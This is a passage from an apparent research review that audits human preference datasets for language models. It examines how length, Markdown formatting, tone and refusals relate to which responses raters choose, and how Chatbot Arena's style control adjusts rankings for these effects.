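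The 89% is a share of GPT-4o's explanations, not of the choices the categories can predict. Vodrahalli and colleagues showed 50 people some of the pairs, told them which response had won, and asked them to tick the likely reasons. The participants ticked GPT-4o's reason more than 70% of the time, far more often than a random reason from the dataset. But like GPT-4o, they knew which response had won, and they were guessing at someone else's motives. "Clarity" may well fit the winner in almost any pair, and a rater who simply liked the headings might also have called that response clearer.

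### A comparison of the two methods

Movva and colleagues compared their method with Inverse Constitutional AI on five datasets. For each method, they ran a regression on the top ten features together, controlling for length, and counted how many were statistically significant.

| Dataset | Sparse autoencoder | Inverse Constitutional AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 7 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Community Alignment | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
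| HH-RLHF | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Reddit | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Total | **43 of 50** | **28 of 50** |

With all 20 features in one regression, the totals were 34 and 21. In that regression, Inverse Constitutional AI did better on PKU-SafeRLHF, by 8 to 4.

The team that developed the autoencoder method ran this comparison, although it used the other team's code and settings. The measure also suits the autoencoder. A feature counts only if it adds something to the other nine, which penalises broad principles that overlap, and the autoencoder's training discourages overlap. The autoencoder's features also enter as exact numerical values rather than as written descriptions, while a language model has to read each principle and mark every pair +1, −1 or 0.

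A more practical difference is what each method overlooked. On Chatbot Arena, none of the ten principles mentioned headings, lists and bold text, or the voters' liking for unsafe responses, though both effects are large. The principles tended to be general, such as answering with creativity and clarity, while an auditor looking for hidden preferences needs specific ones. Movva and colleagues see the methods as complementary because each produced features that remained significant alongside the other's.

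### Patterns that a program can check

Both methods rely on a language model to decide whether a description fits a response. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) avoids this by having GPT-4o write each pattern as a short piece of code that returns true or false, such as a test for whether a response has more than 300 words. The code always returns the same result for the same text.

GPT-4o proposes the patterns from sample texts without seeing the labels, and a second model checks that each pattern's code matches its description. After removing duplicates, the researchers run every pattern on the data and test whether it is associated with a label. To guard against chance associations, they look for associations in one part of the data and keep only those that hold up in another part, correcting for the number of patterns tried.

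One audit of this kind examined RewardBench 2, a benchmark with six subsets for testing reward models. In the Focus subset, it found 163 significant patterns. Responses of more than 300 words had 6.4 times the odds of being rejected, and responses with more than three bullet points had 6.1 times the odds. Apologetic words were strongly associated with the chosen response in the safety subset, as was the phrase "let me help you solve this step by step" in the maths subset.

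Ravuru and Srivastava read the Focus result as support for earlier findings of format bias, but its direction is opposite to that in Chatbot Arena, where chosen responses are longer on average. A reward model that had learned to favour length would do badly on Focus. Because RewardBench 2 is a designed test, its patterns may come from how its makers produced the responses rather than from anyone's preferences. In another subset, one significant pattern was the names of the Hogwarts houses from *Harry Potter*, which the researchers attribute to the topics of particular questions.

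In a subset on following precise instructions, the method tried 95 candidate patterns and found no link between surface features and the labels. Either no such link exists, or a short program can't express it. The method also can't detect tone, topic or most matters of style, so it can add to the other two methods but not replace them.

The full UNMASK procedure also tests whether a trained model relies on a pattern, by editing the pattern out of a text and checking whether the model's prediction changes. The researchers didn't run this test for RewardBench 2, but they did for a task in which a model judges whether one sentence follows from another. They tested two older language models on ten patterns in the training data. BERT relied on nine of them and RoBERTa on six, and neither relied on the pattern with the strongest statistical association. An audit of the labels can therefore find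 patterns that a model can learn, but a separate test is needed to show whether it has learned them.

### How much of the labels the features explain

Even a perfect list of features could not predict every choice, because raters disagree and sometimes click carelessly. Movva and colleagues therefore compare their features with a reward model, a 3-billion-parameter language model they trained on the full text of the same pairs. An 8-billion-parameter version was generally no better.

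The measure is AUC, which here is the chance that a predictor gives a higher score to a random pair in which response A won than to a random pair in which response B won. Guessing gives 0.5. The last column shows how much of the reward model's improvement over 0.5 the features recover.

| Dataset | 32 features | Full embedding | Reward model | Share recovered by the features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
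| Chatbot Arena | 0.700 | 0.712 | 0.716 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.674 | 0.722 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.711 | 0.769 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.770 | 0.833 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.647 | 0.789 | 30% |
| Average | **0.672** | **0.703** | **0.766** | **67%** |

About four active features per pair recover two thirds of the improvement, which is a strong result. However, it applies to the features' numerical values, which the descriptions match only loosely. Someone with only the descriptions would probably predict the choices less well.

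The shares also depend on how well the reward model performs. Chatbot Arena has the highest share partly because its reward model has the lowest AUC of the five. The features predict Reddit votes slightly better than Chatbot Arena votes, but the reward model predicts Reddit votes much better still, so the share for Reddit is only 65%.

HH-RLHF stands out because the features recover less than a third of what the reward model learned, so most of what its raters rewarded is missing from the list. But Sharma and colleagues' regression used about two dozen readable features and predicted choices in the helpful part of the same dataset about as well as Anthropic's much larger preference model. By that measure, describable features explain nearly everything a model can learn from those labels.

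The use of different measures, AUC and accuracy, doesn't explain the discrepancy. If the scores for the two outcomes follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.789 corresponds to an accuracy of about 72%, which matches the accuracy of Anthropic's model. An AUC of 0.587 corresponds to about 56%, far below the regression's 71.3%.

A better explanation is that the two sets of features draw on different information. Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 read the whole conversation and judge broad qualities such as relevance and truthfulness, while the autoencoder gets only the embeddings of the two responses, without the prompt. In the table, the full embedding reaches 0.647 on HH-RLHF, so about 70% of the gap between the features and the reward model is already there before the autoencoder reduces the embedding to 32 features. Short descriptions can account for only the remaining 30%.

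The prompt seems to matter more in HH-RLHF than in other datasets. When Movva and colleagues let the effect of a response's embedding vary with the prompt, the AUC on HH-RLHF rose from 0.647 to 0.674, while the average gain across datasets was below 0.01. They suggest that part of the gap reflects whether a response is correct for its particular prompt. The make-up of the dataset may also contribute, because its two parts reward different behaviour. Directness counts in a response's favour when someone asks for a recipe but against it when someone asks how to injure a neighbour, and a single weight for directness has to average over both cases.

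The 30% means that differences visible in the responses alone, which include most surface features, explain much less of these raters' choices than they do of choices in Chatbot Arena. It doesn't mean that the raters had tastes that couldn't be put into words. The words that predict their choices, such as "relevant" and "truthful", are also too broad to reveal much about hidden preferences.

Whether some part of a shared preference resists description altogether is a harder question, because an audit can always have missed a feature. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, tried to estimate how much such missing features are worth. They studied judgments in seven fields, including fiction, journalism, law and mathematics, but no chatbot preferences. They ran four discovery methods in repeated rounds and recorded how many of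 the proposed criteria were new each time. If a fraction μ of the last round's criteria were new and that round improved predictions by G, they put the value of everything still undiscovered at no more than

G × μ / (1 − μ)

plus an allowance for rare but important criteria. For example, if the last round added 1 point of accuracy and 20% of its criteria were new, the undiscovered ones would be worth at most another 0.25 points before the allowance. The estimate assumes that the methods find the most useful criteria first.

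Even with this correction, a model trained on the full texts predicted the judgments better than any set of written criteria and programs. The criteria and programs captured at least 85% of the predictable preference in law, journalism, coding and mathematics, and less in peer review and fiction. The gap was widest for votes by large communities and tended to grow with the number of judges. Chatbot Arena also collects votes from a large crowd, but 32 features come close to matching a reward model on its data. The gap there may be small because the voters' shared preferences are unusually simple, or because the reward model, which scores 0.716, also fails to capture the subtler ones.

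## Length: how strongly longer responses are preferred

Raters tend to prefer longer responses in PRISM, Chatbot Arena, HH-RLHF and WebGPT. It is harder to say how strong this preference is, because researchers have measured it in rating points, words and percentages of pairs. They also disagree about whether it is a bias, since longer answers often contain more useful content.

### Ratings in PRISM

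The estimate with the most controls comes from PRISM. Chen and colleagues found that a response one standard deviation longer than the others in its conversation received 5.56 more points on the 100-point scale, with the model, the screen position and eleven other features held constant. That is about a tenth of the 52-point gap between the best and worst responses in a typical conversation. Similarity to the prompt, a stand-in for relevance, came second at 3.69 points.

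People in PRISM still preferred longer responses despite its 50-word limit. But the median response in the analysis has 57 words, so most comparisons are between short answers, and the result doesn't show whether people would prefer 800 words to 400.

In later turns, where both responses came from the same model, the coefficient for length fell to 1.84. If differences between models caused the whole drop, they would account for about two thirds of the first-turn effect.

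However, the other coefficients fell too. Relevance dropped from 3.69 to 1.12, a slightly larger proportional drop than length's, and coherence dropped from 1.58 to 0.83. A confounder that affects only length can't explain these drops, but we would expect them if people rate two answers from the same model more alike. Two thirds is therefore better read as the most that differences between models could have contributed to the length effect. The remaining 1.84 points are more than eleven standard errors from zero, so they are not plausibly due to chance.

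Length also mattered more in some conversations. Its coefficient rose by 1.38 points for each standard deviation of prompt length, and by 1.68 points when the topic was controversial. Both results make sense if people want information, because a long prompt usually contains more to answer and a controversial topic has more sides to cover.

Participants tended to describe longer responses as more factual and informative, and as summarising more viewpoints. These associations were weak, at about 0.09 standard deviations each with the other features held constant. Participants were also giving their impressions, and may have assumed that a long answer was informative without checking what it contained, so PRISM can't show whether longer responses informed people better or only seemed to.

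### Word counts in Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF

In Chatbot Arena, chosen responses average 192 words, 20% more than the 160-word average for rejected responses. This comparison does not control for anything, including which model wrote the response.

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues made the same comparison for two datasets in which GPT-4 chose the better response. The chosen responses were 36% longer than the rejected ones in a collection of AlpacaEval comparisons (325 words against 239), but only 13% longer in UltraFeedback (198 against 175). The researchers suggest that the difference came from the instructions. For UltraFeedback, GPT-4 had to score truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction-following separately, which may have drawn its attention away from appearance. The two datasets also contain different responses, so the instructions may not fully explain the difference. Because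 the gap varied this much with the same judge, average lengths are evidently a poor guide to how much a judge prefers longer responses.

Oprea and Bâra describe the preference for longer responses in HH-RLHF as modest. The chosen texts average 956 characters and the rejected ones 940, a difference of 16 characters (2.87 words), or less than 2%. But these averages appear to include the conversation before the final response, which is the same in both texts. Including it lowers the percentage difference without changing the difference in characters.

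Another figure for HH-RLHF gives a stronger impression. In a test set drawn from it, the chosen response is the longer one in 58% of pairs, according to Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*. The two figures can both be right. Suppose that the responses in every pair differ by 18 words and that the longer one wins 58% of the time. The average gap between chosen and rejected responses is then

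0.58 × 18 − 0.42 × 18 = 2.9 words

When length differences are averaged across pairs, the pairs in which the shorter response wins cancel most of the difference from the pairs in which the longer one wins. The average difference can therefore be small even when people prefer longer responses fairly regularly.

### The length heuristic across datasets

The 58% is the accuracy of the length heuristic. In 2023, Singhal and colleagues applied the heuristic to three other datasets while investigating why RLHF made models' answers longer. The table also shows the accuracy of a reward model trained on each dataset. The last column divides the heuristic's margin over 50% by the reward model's margin over 50%.

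| Dataset | Source of the labels | Length heuristic | Reward model | Heuristic's share of the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | Contractors | 55.7% | 61.5% | 50% |
| HH-RLHF test pairs | Crowdworkers | 58% | 70.1% | 40% |
| Stack Exchange | Upvotes on technical answers | 59.6% | 70% | 48% |
| RLCD | **No human raters** | 63.1% | 80% | 44% |

RLCD has the highest figure, 63.1%, but it contains no human judgments. Its developers had a language model write the responses, gave it instructions for some of them such as to generate unhelpful outputs, and labeled the responses according to the instructions. The figure therefore reflects the model's tendency to write more briefly, in many cases, when told to be unhelpful, and doesn't measure what people prefer. Stack Exchange labels do come from people, but like Reddit's they are based on upvotes, not direct comparisons.

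Even the two datasets with paid raters are hard to compare, because the heuristic's accuracy depends on how noisy the labels are. If raters started clicking at random on half of all pairs, the heuristic would drop from 60% accuracy to 55%, even though the raters' taste had not changed. A reward model's accuracy gives a rough idea of how predictable the labels are. WebGPT's labels are hard to predict by any method, so a 5.7-point lead for length is large relative to how predictable they are. WebGPT has the weakest lean toward longer responses in the third column and the strongest in the last.

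The shares in the last column are approximate, because the two teams that trained the reward models used different base models and test pairs. The shares also don't measure how much of a reward model's success comes from length, since a model can pick the same response for another reason.

The figures from PRISM and Chatbot Arena aren't directly comparable. The coefficient of 5.56 rating points comes from a regression with many controls, while the heuristic and the average word counts have no controls. The responses also differ, and PRISM's participants had little chance to reject one for being far too long.

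Counting the datasets in which longer responses are preferred can also overstate the evidence about human preferences. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) found in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* that chosen responses are generally longer in 14 widely used preference datasets. But GPT-4 supplied the labels in some of them, and two are versions of UltraFeedback. In the one based on Anthropic's data, GPT-4 wrote the preferred responses, so the crowdworkers' choices can't explain their length.

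### The dispute over bias

Preferring a longer answer because it explains more is not obviously a mistake. *One Bias After Another* (2026), a study of reward models, therefore defines length bias narrowly. Under its definition, a reward model may favor longer answers in general, but length should not change the reward when correctness stays the same, so that wordiness alone can't make a wrong answer win. The equivalent question for human raters is which answer they would choose if the extra words added nothing.

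Some researchers who try to remove the effect of length from rewards accept that people may have good reasons to prefer longer responses. Zhao and colleagues leave open whether human preferences are entirely independent of length. They point out that people tend to rate a thorough explanation with evidence above a brief, vague one, and that some users ask for detail in their prompts. Singhal and colleagues also grant that length may reflect informativeness. If it does, removing every trace of length from the labels would also remove part of what people value.

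The argument that the preference for length is a bias depends on longer answers winning without being better. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), a study of responses to clinical cases, found that winning responses were systematically longer than losing ones, yet preference was negatively associated with scores on safety-critical criteria. This is stronger evidence than length alone because it includes a separate measure of quality. But it doesn't show that length caused the wins, and a less safe answer can still be more informative in other ways.

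Raters may also use length as a shortcut. *compar:IA* (2026) describes a public site where the French government collects votes on pairs of model responses, much as Chatbot Arena does. The paper notes that some users may not read both responses carefully and may instead judge by length, tone or formatting, and that these effects are hard to separate from what users genuinely prefer.

### Splitting length into information and desirability

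Hu and colleagues tried to separate the reasons for preferring a longer response. They propose that a judge's view of quality depends on two parts added together:

quality ∝ desirability + information mass

*Desirability* covers properties that don't depend on length, such as correctness, consistency and the absence of toxic language. *Information mass* is the amount of information in the response, measured as conditional entropy, which is low when the text is repetitive and usually rises with length.

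Hu and colleagues conclude that length affects the win rate mainly by adding information. They tested this mainly with GPT-4 as the judge, so most of their results describe a model's preferences. They compared GPT-4's normal answers to 805 prompts with altered versions. Versions that repeated the normal answer three times added length but no information, and they lost more often than they won. Answers full of broad, unrelated details also lost, so GPT-4 was clearly not just picking the longer text. Answers written with instructions to be detailed won 65.8% of the time, and concise ones won 16.0%.

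The experiments don't fully support that conclusion. Pasting the same answer three times is so obvious a fault that even a judge with a strong preference for longer answers might reject it. The disputed cases involve padding that a reader could miss, such as an introduction that restates the question. Entropy also can't distinguish useful from useless information, since the answers with unrelated details had about as much entropy as the normal ones.

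Desirability is an even looser concept. Hu and colleagues define it as the probability that the judge accepts the response, so any result that information mass doesn't explain can count as a change in desirability. They had GPT-4 write answers of different lengths and compared these with its normal answers, which averaged 364 words. The win rate rose from 20.7% for answers averaging 146 words to 71.2% for those averaging 708, then fell to 67.0% at 913 words, although entropy was still rising. Hu and colleagues attribute the fall to lower desirability, such as less consistency, but they did not measure that separately. The fall still shows that GPT-4's preference for longer answers has a limit.

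They also had 25 people who work in technology and know language models well compare the answers. These people preferred the detailed version to the normal answer 61.6% of the time and the concise version to the normal answer 10.8% of the time, so they chose the concise version even less often than GPT-4 did. Hu and colleagues then replaced each normal answer with one closer in length to the version under test. The detailed version won 56.0% of these comparisons and the concise version won 29.6%, so matching the length moved both rates nearly halfway to 50%.

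This suggests that people preferred detailed answers largely, but not entirely, because of their length. The matching used bands 200 words wide, though, so a concise answer could still be much shorter than its rival. The result also did not extend to other models. Concise answers by Llama 3 70B won 5.7% of the time against GPT-4's normal answers and 7.2% against those of similar length. GPT-4's answers may have been better, in which case matching the lengths could not have raised Llama's win rate much.

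### Lawyers and longer weak answers

In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked practising lawyers to compare responses, then changed the responses' length and asked the same lawyers to judge again. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the responses to 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality, called intermediate, good and excellent. The better response was also the longer one in 99.3% of the comparisons, and the lawyers preferred it 66.9% of the time.

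To reverse the difference in length, the researchers kept the excellent answers and had the model rewrite the weaker ones. If a weaker answer had been 300 words shorter than the excellent one, the new version was meant to be about 300 words longer than the excellent one. Twelve of the lawyers judged 300 of these revised pairs. They preferred the excellent answer 43.7% of the time, down from 70.3% in the original pairs.

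Yang and colleagues separate the effects with the same arithmetic as in the invented example about lists. If Q is the advantage of the excellent answer apart from length and L is the advantage of being longer, both in percentage points, then

50 + Q + L = 70.3
50 + Q − L = 43.7

This gives L = 13.3 and Q = 7.0, so about two thirds of the excellent answer's original advantage was associated with length. With only 12 lawyers, the estimates are imprecise, and the 95% interval for L is 5.7 to 20.5 points.

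The amount of extra length seemed to matter less than which answer was longer. In the original comparisons, lawyers preferred the better answer in 64.0% of the quarter of pairs with the smallest differences in length, and in 65.7% of the quarter with the largest. If they valued the extra words for their content, a larger difference should have raised this rate by more, especially since the longer answer was also meant to be the better one. This is some evidence that the lawyers used length as a shortcut, but the pairs with large and small differences may have differed in other ways.

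The experiment does not prove that the lawyers had a length bias. The model wrote new answers with more room instead of padding the weaker ones, and the new answers may have contained useful analysis that the originals lacked. Yang and colleagues say their calculation can't separate the two possibilities.

### Evidence that could settle the dispute

A decisive test would need human raters and pairs in which length and information vary separately. Researchers could take an ordinary answer and write a longer version that makes the same points in more words, without obvious repetition. Raters should prefer the longer version if they reward length for its own sake, but be indifferent to the extra words or dislike them if they want information.

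A second set of pairs could keep the length equal and give one answer more relevant points. If raters choose based on information, they should clearly prefer that answer. Someone other than the raters would have to check the points, because raters' own sense of how informative an answer is may depend on its length.

In these tests, careless reading could still be mistaken for a taste for length. A rater who wants information but only skims the answers might choose the padded one because it looks more thorough. Researchers could detect this by asking some raters questions about both answers before they choose. If the preference for padding disappeared in that group, raters had been using length to guess at content. If it remained, they were rewarding length even when they knew it added nothing.

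## Formatting: lists, headings, bold text and emoji

Models can format their answers with Markdown, a set of plain-text codes. Asterisks around a word make it bold, a number sign at the start of a line makes it a heading, and hyphens make a bulleted list. Chat sites usually render these codes, so voters see the formatted text. Formatted answers also tend to be longer, so auditors have to hold length constant before attributing any wins to formatting.

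Even then, formatted responses win more often in Chatbot Arena, Community Alignment and PRISM. The size of the effect is much less clear. Estimates for Chatbot Arena alone range from substantial to barely noticeable, depending on what else the researchers control for.

### Win rates with length held constant

In Chatbot Arena, a response with more Markdown formatting (headings, lists and bold text) wins about 60% of the time against one of equal length, based on the win-rate change of +19 points that Movva and colleagues report. The two responses differ in Markdown formatting in 45% of pairs, more often than they differ in any other feature the paper describes for that dataset.

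The effect in Community Alignment is larger but applies to fewer pairs. Responses written in paragraphs instead of bullet points have a win-rate change of −48 points, which means they win about 26% of the time against a list of equal length. This is the largest effect of any feature in the dataset, although it is also the one individual raters disagree about most. The two responses differ on this feature in 16% of pairs. Multiplying each effect by its share of pairs gives 8.6 points for Chatbot Arena and 7.7 for Community Alignment, so formatting may matter about equally in the two datasets overall.

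For PRISM, Chen and colleagues counted the lines that contained a list item, a heading or bold text. A response with one standard deviation more of this formatting scored 1.93 points higher on the 100-point scale, about a third of the 5.56 points for length. The estimate is about ten standard errors from zero. Unlike length, formatting did not detectably matter more when the prompt was long or the topic controversial. PRISM's answers are so short that they have little room for headings or long lists, so formatting could matter more in longer answers.

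Some of Movva and colleagues' other features show the opposite pattern. In Chatbot Arena, a feature described as "no lists or multiple options/steps" has a win-rate change of +6 points, and a similar feature in PRISM has a change of +5. Both descriptions combine layout with content, and someone who asks for a recommendation may prefer one answer to six options regardless of layout.

HH-RLHF can barely measure preferences about formatting. None of the 24 features that Movva and colleagues describe in it concerns Markdown or lists, which suggests that its paired responses rarely differ in these ways. Other older data have the same limitation. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues found bold text in only about 2% of responses in a collection of 700,000 pairs that includes HH-RLHF, Reddit comments and UltraFeedback. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas,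 2026) reports an average of 13 bold passages per response in Chatbot Arena votes from 2024 and 2025. HH-RLHF's crowdworkers may have had preferences about bold text as strong as those of today's voters, but few of their comparisons could reveal them.

### Formatting in chosen and rejected responses

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues also counted how many chosen and rejected responses contain each pattern. People labelled the Chatbot Arena data, and GPT-4 labelled the other two datasets. Each cell gives the percentage for chosen responses, then for rejected ones.

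| Pattern | Chatbot Arena (**people**) | AlpacaEval (**GPT-4**) | UltraFeedback (**GPT-4**) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | 7.6 / 4.5 | 32.1 / 9.3 | 3.3 / 2.0 |
| Lists | 38.8 / 31.7 | 57.2 / 43.0 | 34.2 / 23.3 |
| Exclamation marks | 18.5 / 15.8 | 21.9 / 18.8 | 23.4 / 24.0 |
| Links | 1.20 / 1.08 | 1.58 / 1.32 | 3.17 / 2.32 |
| Emoji | 0.07 / 0.62 | 1.64 / 1.04 | 1.05 / 1.05 |

The figures for links come from a different version of the paper than the others, with different samples of the AlpacaEval and UltraFeedback comparisons.

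In Chatbot Arena, bold text is 1.7 times as common in chosen responses as in rejected ones. The chosen responses are also 20% longer, which gives them more room for every pattern in the table. Length alone could plausibly explain why exclamation marks are 17% more common in chosen responses, and perhaps most of the 23% difference for lists. It is less likely to explain the difference in bold text.

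Zhang, Xiong and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 typically favours these patterns more strongly than people do. The table supports this for lists, but for bold text the evidence comes only from AlpacaEval, where bold text is 3.5 times as common in chosen responses as in rejected ones. In UltraFeedback the ratio is about the same as in Chatbot Arena. AlpacaEval compares each of 258 models with GPT-4's answers. If the strongest models use the most bold text, it will be common in winning responses whether or not the judge favours it.

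They also conclude that GPT-4 favours emoji and links and that people do not. The responses voters chose contain links slightly more often than those they rejected, but the difference is only about 60 responses out of nearly 50,000 on each side. Chance could produce a gap of that size, so the data are consistent with either no preference for links or a small one.

The human figure for emoji is suspicious because it implies that about 36 chosen responses contained emoji, compared with 307 rejected ones. No other pattern is nearly as imbalanced. A misplaced decimal point could explain this, since 0.73% instead of 0.073% would put the chosen responses slightly ahead. GPT-4's labels also do not favour emoji in every dataset. In UltraFeedback, the shares of chosen and rejected responses with emoji are practically equal. The contrast between people and GPT-4 on emoji therefore depends on one doubtful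 number and one dataset.

### Chatbot Arena's style control

If voters reward formatting, a developer can raise a model's rank by making it use more headings and lists. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* introduced a correction for this in August 2024, called style control. Style control extends the ranking's Bradley–Terry formula with terms for the differences in style between the two responses:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄))

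Here β_A and β_B are the scores of the two models. The four z values are the differences in length, lists, headings and bold text, and each γ is the weight on one of these differences. The regression estimates the scores and the weights together. If a model wins mostly when its answers are longer and more formatted than the other model's, the style terms account for many of those wins and its score falls.

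Each difference is relative to the total for both responses:

(amount in A − amount in B) / (amount in A + amount in B)

In relative length, a 40-token answer is very different from a 20-token one (0.33), while a 520-token answer is almost the same as a 500-token one (0.02). LMSYS then normalises the four measures so their weights are comparable.

| Controls in the regression | Length | Lists | Headings | Bold text |
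|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |
| Markdown only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Both | **0.249** | **0.031** | **0.024** | **0.019** |

When the regression includes both length and Markdown, one additional unit of length raises a response's chance of winning from 50% to 56%, while one additional unit of all three kinds of Markdown raises it only to 52%. When the regression leaves out length, the same increase in Markdown raises the chance to 55%, so most of the apparent preference for Markdown overlaps with the preference for length. Adding Markdown to the regression reduces the length coefficient only slightly.

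The correction still moved some models a long way. These are their places in the overall ranking, where several models can share a place:

| Model | No control | Length only | Markdown only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
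| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, small models that had ranked level with much larger ones, fell five and twelve places respectively. Claude 3 Opus rose six places and gained more from the Markdown control than from the length control, which suggests that its answers were lightly formatted for their length. Llama 3.1 405B has the same overall rank with both controls as with none, although LMSYS writes that it rose substantially. On the harder prompts, it moved from fourth to third.

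LMSYS acknowledges that style-controlled scores are not a pure measure of substance. A model that explains its reasoning may write answers that are both longer and better, and style control can then wrongly attribute some of its wins to length. LMSYS hoped to address this with randomised trials of length and Markdown.

### Why the estimates for Chatbot Arena differ

Movva and colleagues and LMSYS both analyzed votes from the same site and held length constant. Movva and colleagues found a win-rate change of +19 points, while LMSYS's three Markdown weights together amount to a change of about 4 points.

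One likely reason is that LMSYS's regression gives each model its own score and Movva and colleagues' does not. If strong models format heavily, some of their wins will count towards Markdown in Movva and colleagues' regression, but towards the models' own scores in LMSYS's.

The controls for length also differ. Movva and colleagues use the difference in word count, which treats 20 extra words the same in a short answer as in a long one. If voters respond to relative length instead, this control misses part of the length effect. The estimated effect of formatting could then include that part, because longer answers tend to have more formatting.

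The samples and contrasts also differ. Movva and colleagues left out questions with objectively correct answers and included votes from 2025. Their figure covers only pairs whose responses clearly differ in formatting, while LMSYS's weights describe a change of one normalised unit, which may be a smaller contrast. Adding model scores to Movva and colleagues' regression would show how much of the 19 points depends on which model wrote the response.

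### Newer analyses of votes

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar ranking on another platform. Registered users chat with a model of their choice, and the site occasionally asks them to compare that model's next response with one from a hidden rival. Scale AI sells data and evaluation services to AI developers, so it has a commercial interest in a ranking that people trust. It also keeps the votes private, so outsiders cannot check the results.

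Scale AI reports that users prefer longer responses, richer formatting and, more surprisingly, longer loading times. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini often returned plain text, and Scale AI used their output unchanged rather than asking them for Markdown. When Scale AI controlled for Markdown alone, o3 moved from ninth to fifth in the ranking. o4-mini's score also rose, but it stayed twelfth.

However, o3 was ninth again after Scale AI also controlled for length and loading time. Either of those controls alone lowered its rank. The Markdown result is therefore consistent with voters penalising plain text, but a single model's rank depends heavily on which controls the company chooses. Running o3 with and without an instruction to use Markdown would have been a more direct test.

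Fradkin and colleagues analyzed 128,317 Chatbot Arena votes from the summer of 2024 and from April to July 2025 in more detail. They counted numbered lists, bulleted lists, headings and bold passages separately, and recorded whether each response had a table, emoji or a link. Their regression also included a score for each model and a language model's rating of each response's factual accuracy. Accuracy mattered most to voters, but style still mattered after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

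Fradkin and colleagues' results also suggest that voters value links more than the older counts indicate. In a simulation, they told Gemini 2.5 Pro about a user's tastes and used the fitted regression to predict whether that user would prefer the new response. Links accounted for 42% of the predicted gain over a fresh response generated without that information. Only 4% of ordinary responses contain a link, so most of this gain presumably came from adding links rather than removing them. However, no real user judged the new responses, and the prediction is less certain because links were rare in the original votes.

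### What formatting may stand for

Even if stronger models format more, that does not fully explain why formatted answers win. In PRISM, formatting still predicts higher ratings after Chen and colleagues remove each model's average. In Community Alignment, a single model wrote most of the responses, so differences between models cannot explain much of the 48-point effect.

These controls remove only each model's average quality, so the formatted answer may still be the better one. Fradkin and colleagues found that differences between models' averages account for 9% of the variation in judged accuracy, and the rest is between responses from the same model. Adding accuracy to the regression helps, but it doesn't control for other qualities such as relevance or practical usefulness.

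In Community Alignment, some of the 48-point preference for lists may reflect a preference for practical advice. Raters there also strongly favour concrete suggestions, and lists suit practical steps better than general reflection. Practical advice doesn't explain the whole effect, however, because Movva and colleagues found that the preference for lists remained statistically significant in a regression with the dataset's other leading features.

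Raters may also prefer formatted answers because they are easier to read. One Community Alignment rater, choosing among plans for a bike tour, wrote that "the list format helps me better read and understand the route planned". That is a good reason to prefer a list, and removing the preference from the training data would make answers less useful to readers like this one.

People may also prefer formatted answers because a tidy layout makes them look more carefully prepared than they are. None of the regressions can distinguish this from easier reading, because both explanations predict that the formatted response wins. An experiment could, by showing people the same answer in plain text, with key terms in bold, and with arbitrary words in bold. If people preferred the arbitrary bold to plain text, they would be responding to appearance, since bold on arbitrary words shouldn't make an answer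 easier to read.

The evidence for an effect of appearance is indirect. In PRISM, participants rated chosen responses as more helpful and more creative when they had more lists and headings than the alternatives. Of the twelve features, formatting had the strongest association with both ratings, but the associations were weak (0.07 and 0.06 standard deviations). A list can make an answer more helpful, but it is harder to see how it makes the ideas more creative. The preference for slow responses on Scale AI's platform may have a similar cause. The company suggests that users take a longer wait as a sign of more careful thought, but notes that something else about the slower responses could explain the preference.

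## Tone, confidence, agreement and refusal: preferences that differ between datasets

Longer and more heavily formatted responses win in most of the audited datasets. Findings about tone and refusal generalize less well, because some features that help a response in one dataset hurt it in another. For example, informal language helps on Reddit and Chatbot Arena but hurts in PRISM.

Movva and colleagues estimated the following win-rate changes with length held constant. A change of −14 points corresponds to a win rate of about 43%, and −31 to about 35%.

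| Dataset | Feature of the response | Win-rate change | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 | 23% |
| HH-RLHF | Engages with violent or illegal requests | −14 | 9% |
| HH-RLHF | Gives direct advice instead of asking clarifying questions | +7 | 24% |
| PRISM | Neutral, formal tone | +9 | 10% |
| PRISM | Asserts definitive opinions | −8 | 23% |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 | 20% |
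| Reddit | Informal language or slang | +7 | 10% |
| Reddit | Gives a definitive answer | +8 | 12% |
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | **−31** | 16% |
| Chatbot Arena | Cautious, noncommittal framing | −21 | 22% |

Each dataset has its own autoencoder, so two rows with similar wording may not measure quite the same thing.

### Refusals and unsafe requests

Refusing a request lowers a response's chance of being chosen on Chatbot Arena more than any other feature Movva and colleagues found there. They read the pairs where this feature was strongest and judged the refusals correct because the requests were toxic. In these pairs, voters almost always chose the other response, which often contained unsafe content. Voters also disfavoured responses that avoided sexual descriptions or roleplay (−14). That effect stayed the same when the researchers dropped every pair with an explicit refusal,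 so a dislike of being refused can't fully explain it.

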